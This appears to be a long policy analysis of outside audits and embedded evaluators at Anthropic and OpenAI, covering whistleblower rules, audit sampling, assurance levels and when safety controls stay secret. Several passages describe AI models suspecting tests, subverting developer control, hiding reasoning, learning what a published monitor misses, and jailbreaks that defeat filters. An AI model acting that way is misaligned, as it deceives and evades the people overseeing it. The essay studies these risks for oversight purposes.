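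*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 have largely confirmed this.

### Secrecy agreements and federal bills

SB 53's limits on contracts address a problem that had already arisen at OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. After the report, Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

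In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules prohibit companies, including private ones, from obstructing reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

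These agreements affected what outsiders could learn, and no document would have revealed that effect. While the agreements were in force, a former employee's silence could mean either that there was nothing to criticize or that speaking would cost too much. They became public only because some people took the risk of speaking.

Federal protection for employees who report safety problems still depends largely on whether the problem also involves a possible breach of securities law. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who reports a danger that wouldn't matter to investors may have no such protection.

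The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. It would cover current employees, former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if nobody had broken the law, and a company couldn't make them waive this right. Congress was still deadlocked over AI legislation in August 2026, according to The Next Web.

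The bill is much broader than SB 53's whistleblower chapter but, like that chapter, it protects reports to officials and supervisors, not to journalists. Its value to the public would depend on whether the officials who received a warning had the power to investigate it and were willing to publish their findings.

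## What can auditors check from inside a company?

Auditors can go through a company's records at any time, whereas employees reveal what they happen to see, usually after something has gone wrong. Auditors can also publish a conclusion that outsiders can use without seeing the records. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms they negotiated with each evaluator.

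### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a company promises to run a biology filter on every conversation and to keep successful attacks on the filter below 1%. A tester would attack the filter and count the successes. A compliance reviewer would search the logs for conversations the filter had not run on. Someone judging adequacy would ask whether 1% is low enough for a model that could help make a weapon.

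A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others. It can follow its own rules perfectly even if those rules are lax. Anthropic's biology classifiers could have passed every test during the months when they weren't running on contractors' conversations.

Most outside work so far has been testing, often under tight limits. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. Testers may also not see the finished product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the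 fix worked.

Even a perfect test of the finished model would miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was already working toward becoming an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because a research prototype was mainly responsible and OpenAI staff had seen warnings that never reached the right people.

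### Designing a compliance review

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (GovAI, 2025) divides the design of a review into six questions and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. The answers below illustrate how much two reviews could differ and are not the paper's recommendations.

| Question | A light review | A demanding review |
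| --- | --- | --- |
| Who conducts it? | A consulting firm the company already uses | A team with AI specialists and no other business with the company |
| What can the reviewer see? | Documents the company selects | Logs, internal messages, and interviews with staff the reviewer picks |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | One overall pass or fail | A finding on each commitment, with a note where the wording is too vague to judge |
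| What becomes public? | The fact that a review took place | The findings, with every redaction marked |
| How do the findings affect decisions? | Managers read them | A release waits until the company has fixed serious breaches |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Before major releases and after serious incidents |

According to the paper, reviews should improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they have three drawbacks: security risks from sharing secrets, expense, and possible damage to the company's reputation. The paper suggests using practices from other industries to reduce these drawbacks. The risk to its reputation gives a company a reason to prefer the light version, and it could still truthfully announce that an outside party had reviewed its compliance. Readers need the answers to all six questions to judge how much assurance such an announcement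 provides.

### How many decisions must an auditor check?

A large developer makes too many safety decisions for an auditor to examine all of them. Suppose a company exempted 10,000 users from its biology filter in a year, and 2% of those exemptions broke its own rules. If the auditor picks 100 exemptions at random, the chance that all of them followed the rules is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the auditor has about an 87% chance of finding at least one breach. Raising that to 95% takes a sample of 149.

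Rarer breaches need much larger samples. If only 0.1% of decisions broke the rules, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. Random sampling can therefore catch common carelessness but is likely to miss a single disastrous breach. The auditor should examine all of the most serious decisions, such as whether to release a new model, which is feasible because there are few of them.

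The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every breach in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding at least one breach among 100 decisions falls from 87% to 63%. Vague rules make this worse, since it is hard to show that a decision violated a duty to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

The calculation no longer applies if the company chooses the sample. The company could hand over 100 of its 9,800 clean decisions, leaving the auditor no chance of finding a breach. Even honest staff may skew the sample by choosing the best-documented cases, since decisions with missing paperwork are probably more likely to have broken the rules.

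A random sample can fail too if the list it comes from is incomplete. If the list left out contractors' conversations, an auditor who only sampled from it would never discover that Anthropic's filters had missed them. The auditor therefore has to draw the sample personally and check the company's list against records kept for another purpose, such as bills for computing power.

### Four levels of assurance

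Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mostly whether a particular system has the properties claimed for it | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
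| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Some errors ruled out across the company, but fraud could still go unnoticed | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, and deeper access to systems and staff | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest checks, including on whether the company is hiding anything | No materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

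The scheme's most useful distinction is between error and fraud. An auditor at the lower levels can find an honest mistake in a system card or confirm that a company has made serious efforts to comply, but a company that deliberately hid a training run could probably still fool the auditor. Readers of even a good AAL-2 report therefore still have to rely on the company's honesty.

The paper also describes how an accurate audit can mislead. It calls this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor draws a conclusion about the whole company from one part of it. There are at least four ways to make this error:

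- The auditor examines the best-behaved product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each component is safe, but the components are dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could steal the model's weights from a poorly protected training system.

This is a good argument for auditing the company as well as its models. It also means that accurate findings can become misleading within days if a model or its filters change. The paper therefore proposes stating the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing it automatically when they no longer apply. Auditors would periodically do deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as who has authority to stop a release, while software would monitor the filters continuously.

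Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work from such a system. But the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the two highest levels.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in the largest banks.

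Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test AI models for dangerous behavior. The fourth, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

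| Evaluator and host | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can delay publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance | Anthropic can require redactions first but can't veto publication |
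| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR agree on a training run; METR sets priorities within it | Donors fund METR | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Both agree on four claims to check | OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Both agree on the topic; OpenAI decides on any extra access | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, for non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay |
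| Goodfire at OpenAI | The work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | To Mowshowitz, it looks like contract work | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

The comment on Goodfire comes from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An engagement that mainly helps the client's own researchers find faults is closer to consulting than to auditing, though Goodfire's findings may well help OpenAI make its models safer.

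Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. This could embarrass Anthropic if a redaction is unreasonable, but does it little harm otherwise.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the limits of Transluce's agreement. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results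 about such models. The full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal models removes one of the main benefits of working inside the company. If Transluce found that an unreleased model could hide its intentions from OpenAI's tests, the board committee would learn about it but the public wouldn't. Transluce considers the pilot a first step and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

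Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger and longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens in everyday internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that was most revealing after the Hugging Face attack. If an employee said that executives had ignored a warning, Apollo would find the claim hard to establish without internal messages.

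Evaluators may not see those messages either. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

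Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the program falls well short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. METR, for instance, can look through records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and decide for itself what to look for, but this meaningful access covers only one training run.

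OpenAI's right to request delays is easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Good terms would treat different kinds of findings differently. Publishing a working jailbreak immediately would help attackers, but a finding that managers skipped a required review gives attackers nothing to exploit, so delaying it would mostly protect the company's reputation.

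OpenAI's four agreements cover how models behave and whether monitors catch misbehavior. None is a general compliance review, so an evaluator could complete all the planned work without checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. The gap is surprising because disputes over that framework are one of the main reasons outsiders want the company's compliance checked.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends a stricter design, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. The assessments would first cover how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover parts of this, but Transluce's will end in six weeks and Apollo's in four months.

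### How METR found an understatement

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best example so far of what inside access can add. The report covered the danger that AI would greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic set its early warning threshold at twice the rate of progress that would otherwise occur.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but put the speedup at less than double. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two"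 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it says the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, when Anthropic's own analysts weren't sure whether it had been crossed. Revealing this took someone who could compare the two versions and was free to publish the difference, because no test of a released model could have shown it.

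According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They also wrote a separate assessment of the company's progress in October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. So even with this access, METR couldn't confidently tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

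Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public can only partly check METR's reasoning.

An earlier review by METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. An audit that reported only whether the conclusion was right would not have revealed these weaknesses in the argument.

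Auditors' right to publish matters as much as their access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which they wrote for METR using only the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, but when a company has a veto, outsiders can't tell whether a favorable review is typical or just the one it allowed. Anthropic was right to give up its veto over METR's newer work.

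### Independence and expertise

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be one because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

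Money is a smaller problem here than in financial auditing. METR runs on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's terms include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

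METR has also criticized Anthropic publicly, which is evidence against the claim that it is too close to the company to do so. It faulted the reasoning in the February report and the wording in the August report. But both times it agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic didn't have to stop anything. It would be a much harder test of METR's independence if an honest verdict meant delaying a model worth billions of dollars.

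Gyges's strongest point is that bank examiners have a legal right to stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, while Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to keep its access. A legal right of access would largely remove that reason, which makes it a better remedy than stricter rules about friendships.

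The shortage of experts is harder to fix quickly. METR, a small organization, examines two of the largest AI developers, as one of Anthropic's main evaluators and one of OpenAI's four. If its methods miss a problem, both companies' assessments will share that gap. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting audit firms subcontract to specialists and accrediting auditors at different levels. Dividing the work should help, because checking whether staff signed off on a release takes experience with records more than a doctorate in machine learning. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).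 Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage of qualified auditors, since a second team could rerun them without designing its own.

### Can auditors check weak rules?

Auditors could judge a company's rules as well as its compliance with them, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to do this for the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine its developers, and models may have learned during training to do well on the existing tests. Companies also rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. Cotra supports roles for outside evaluators, but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "auditing" and "verifying".

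Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which developers would make specific safety claims and evaluators would try to verify or falsify each one. For example, an evaluator could disprove the claim "Our monitors covered all internal use of this model in October" with a single log showing unmonitored use.

In the misalignment section of its August risk report, Anthropic builds its argument from eight numbered claims, so an evaluator can at least tell which evidence is supposed to support which conclusion. But one claim is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that certain harms are "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Because Anthropic hasn't said what probability it means by "unlikely", an evaluator could find serious problems with the evidence and still not know whether the claim was false.

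Cotra's objection applies much less to compliance. Auditors can confirm that a company ran a test before a release or kept its filters on without a science of loss of control. It makes sense to audit those claims now, and to describe verdicts on loss of control as expert opinion and publish as much of the evidence for them as possible.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, but it makes good behavior in those tests weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

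With access to a company's records, an evaluator can study how a model behaved when nobody had set up a test. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's everyday internal use. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought, which may show that a model suspects it is being tested. Both methods can fail, because a capable model might also suspect monitoring during ordinary work or leave the important part of its reasoning unwritten. Apollo therefore also wants to know whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

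Most compliance reviews don't depend on how a model behaves during tests. For example, auditors can check whether a manager approved a release without the required tests.

### Proposals to make outside checks mandatory

Anthropic and OpenAI can end or narrow their programs, and other developers don't have to start one. Three federal proposals would require outside checks. They differ mainly in who could do the checks and what would happen after a bad result.

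Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge the framework itself, so a developer could follow its own rules and still fail. The government could also revoke a careless verifier's license. But the licensing rules would have to be strict enough to outweigh a verifier's temptation to please the developer that hires it. The "auditor of auditors" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, modeled on the public board that inspects American accounting firms, could enforce such rules if it had the power to revoke accreditation.

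Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, is weaker on both points. Evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If an auditor found that a company had skipped half its tests, the failure would be serious but probably wouldn't meet that standard. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. If the final wording overrode Illinois's law, the country could lose its only compulsory audit of frontier developers, along with its rules on auditors' financial independence.

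Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan combines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, described this to a British parliamentary committee as a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

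David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would end up controlling its own regulation. Anthropic could gain if smaller rivals struggled to afford the checks, which is a reason to require the checks only for the largest developers. But the plan's clear advantage over the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own draft is that evaluators inside a company can see a dangerous training run while it is under way, and the government would have the power to stop it.

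## Does security require that controls stay secret?

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see more than they can publish, because the companies can redact their reports. Anthropic says it withholds some details of its safety work because they could help malicious actors, and others, such as details of computing power and training, because they are commercially sensitive. These reasons justify hiding different things. A company that treats them as one can use a good argument for hiding a filter's settings to justify hiding an awkward test result.

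### The case for secrecy

Published controls can help attackers. Someone who knows the danger score at which a filter blocks requests can reword a request until it falls just below. A thief who knows which employees can copy a model's weights can try to bribe them. One successful attack might cause a catastrophe, and a company can't take back what it has published.

Tests can lose their value once they are public, because a model trained on the questions may recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI gave this reason in February 2026 when it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. All the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. A company could also train its model to refuse the published questions from a test of dangerous abilities while leaving the underlying ability intact.

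Details of how a company improved its models can speed up its rivals. Many expensive experiments fail, so learning which idea worked could save a competitor months and give developers with weak safeguards more dangerous models sooner. Anthropic withheld such details when it explained an unusually large jump in ability in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling this its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

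Finally, good controls cost money to develop. A filter that stops attacks without blocking many harmless requests makes a product better. If rivals could copy it for free, the company would have less reason to pay for the next improvement.

Companies often cite both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. In 2023, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" when it declined to publish GPT-4's size, computing power or training data. Readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which detail.

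### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should not have to be secret, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble for its users. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and employees talk, and when a secret gets out, it is much easier to change a key than to replace a whole system.

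Modern encryption follows this principle. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition in which cryptographers tried to break one another's designs, and published it in 2001. The smallest version has a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible keys. An attacker who knew the design and tried a trillion keys per second would still need about 10^19 years to try them all.

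The principle applies well to many of the controls that protect model weights. Even if a company announced that two employees must approve every copy of the weights, a thief would still need both approvals. The company could keep the employees' names private, since publishing them would make the employees targets without helping readers judge the control.

AI filters are different because they have no key. A filter learns a boundary between requests to block and requests to allow, but the boundary has errors, and an attacker needs to find only one. Someone who has the filter's weights can calculate which changes to a request would lower its danger score, make them and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker has to send requests and see which get through, which takes longer and gives the company a chance to notice. Hiding a filter's weights and settings therefore provides real protection.

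Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection, though. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used the weights of openly available models to find strings of text that defeated those models' safeguards. They then tried the strings on models whose weights they had never seen. The attacks worked for about 88% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 54% of those to GPT-4, but only 2% of those to Claude 2.

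Secrecy can also make a company overconfident. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A company should therefore apply Kerckhoffs's principle when it tests a filter, by giving its testers the full design. It can still keep the design from the public as an extra barrier.

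A company can also publish a lot about a filter without releasing its weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic used written rules about permitted and forbidden content to generate training examples for its filters. It also reports that in an automated test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

If a company chooses at random which of an AI agent's actions to check, that choice can work much like a secret key. The company can announce that staff review 5% of the agent's actions in detail, and an attacker still won't know which ones. But the attacker may be the model itself, and a detailed public description of a monitor could enter its training data. The model could then learn what the monitor misses and use that to avoid detection. Companies therefore have good reason to withhold a monitor's exact instructions, but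 much less reason to hide which systems it covers.

### What banks publish and what they hide

Banks and governments protect valuable secrets using public lists of controls, such as NIST's catalogue for federal agencies. The payment card industry publishes its security standard, PCI DSS, which businesses that handle card data must follow. It generally requires passwords of at least 12 characters and a lockout after no more than ten failed attempts. A criminal who reads these rules still doesn't know anyone's password. Publication lets businesses, auditors and software makers work from the same requirements, and lets experts point out gaps.

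A public threshold can still cause trouble if people can easily stay below it. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split large deposits into smaller ones. Congress made this a crime in 1986 and kept the threshold public. Banks also look for suspicious patterns, but they keep their detection settings private, and the law forbids them from telling customers about suspicious activity reports.

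AI companies could make a similar division. A company could publish the maximum failure rate it allows for a biology filter and the rate its tests found, but keep private the score at which the filter blocks a request. Publishing the rates would show the public how well the filter had to work without showing attackers how to get past it.

### When to publish a flaw

Research on software flaws supports both disclosure and secrecy. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made its vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) found that the number of attacks using a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. It also found that attackers had been using those flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy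 hadn't kept users safe either.

Software researchers often compromise by delaying publication of the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. Since July 2025, it has also publicly named the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, so users learn of the problem before the team releases details that could help attackers exploit it.

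This approach would suit many failures of AI controls. When Anthropic's biology filters were missing contractors' conversations, announcing the gap could have helped a malicious contractor, but an attacker could do little with the information once Anthropic had closed it. Jailbreaks are harder to disclose safely, because a company may block the known examples without removing the underlying weakness. It could still publish when it learned of the problem, what kind of safeguard failed and when it responded.

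### Secret questions can contain mistakes

Leaked questions distort test results, but the effect varies by model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' scores on a popular public test with their scores on newly written problems that closely matched it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little sign of having memorized the old ones.

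But fewer people can find mistakes in secret test questions. When OpenAI reviewed some of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, it found faults in at least 59% of the tests used to judge the answers. Outsiders could have found the same faults because the questions were public. If the questions had been secret, readers would have had to trust whoever wrote them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming while making procedures transparent and reproducible where feasible. A tester could publish the method, the scoring rules and some harmless sample questions, and let an independent specialist check the secret questions. After replacing a set of questions, the tester could publish any of the old ones that wouldn't help someone make a weapon. A tester worried about leaks therefore has good reason to hide current questions but little reason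 to hide a score or the existence of a test.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a good test of the argument about rivals. According to Brinsa, the assessment's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but not everyone on the team agreed.

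The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

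METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors added 0.2. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but was much less certain about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

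METR was allowed to list the evidence Anthropic had redacted, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

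This is plausible for some of the material. If a rival learned that one training method had improved efficiency far more than the others, it could put its researchers on that method. Keeping such a fact secret might slow a dangerous race as well as protect Anthropic's profits. But secrecy may not delay rivals for long. OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar benchmark scores four months later. Four months can still matter in this industry, and nobody knows how quickly DeepSeek would have caught up if OpenAI had published more.

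The argument for secrecy is weaker for information that doesn't explain how to improve a model. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on the question. A rival might learn something about Anthropic's priorities from a percentage, but would learn very little about how to train a better model.

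### What readers can still conclude

The redacted report still contains important evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that this rate hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The scores for unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. These scores measure what the models can do without revealing how Anthropic built them, so a company can disclose evidence of acceleration and still keep its methods secret.

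Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Days after the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, as the public evidence had suggested.

Readers have much less basis for judging how much of the acceleration came from AI or how long it will last. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The redactions do more harm because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgments.

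Readers have lost less from other redactions. Sato, of METR, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of these removals affected METR's conclusions. A reviewer can also explain a disagreement without revealing secrets. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It objected mainly that the model might have recognized some of the alignment tests as tests, and it could explain this without publishing anything confidential.

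It is harder to find someone who can judge whether the secrecy was necessary. METR can criticize a redaction, but acknowledges that doing so could affect its future access to companies. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave some internal evidence out of its February 2026 report on automated research. Courts handle such disputes better because a judge can read a document privately and decide whether the other side should see it.

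### Could Anthropic share the report in confidence?

In a letter dated December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused a British House of Commons committee's request for the unredacted report. It described the redacted material as highly commercially sensitive and repeated that the material could accelerate other developers. It also accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard to verify.

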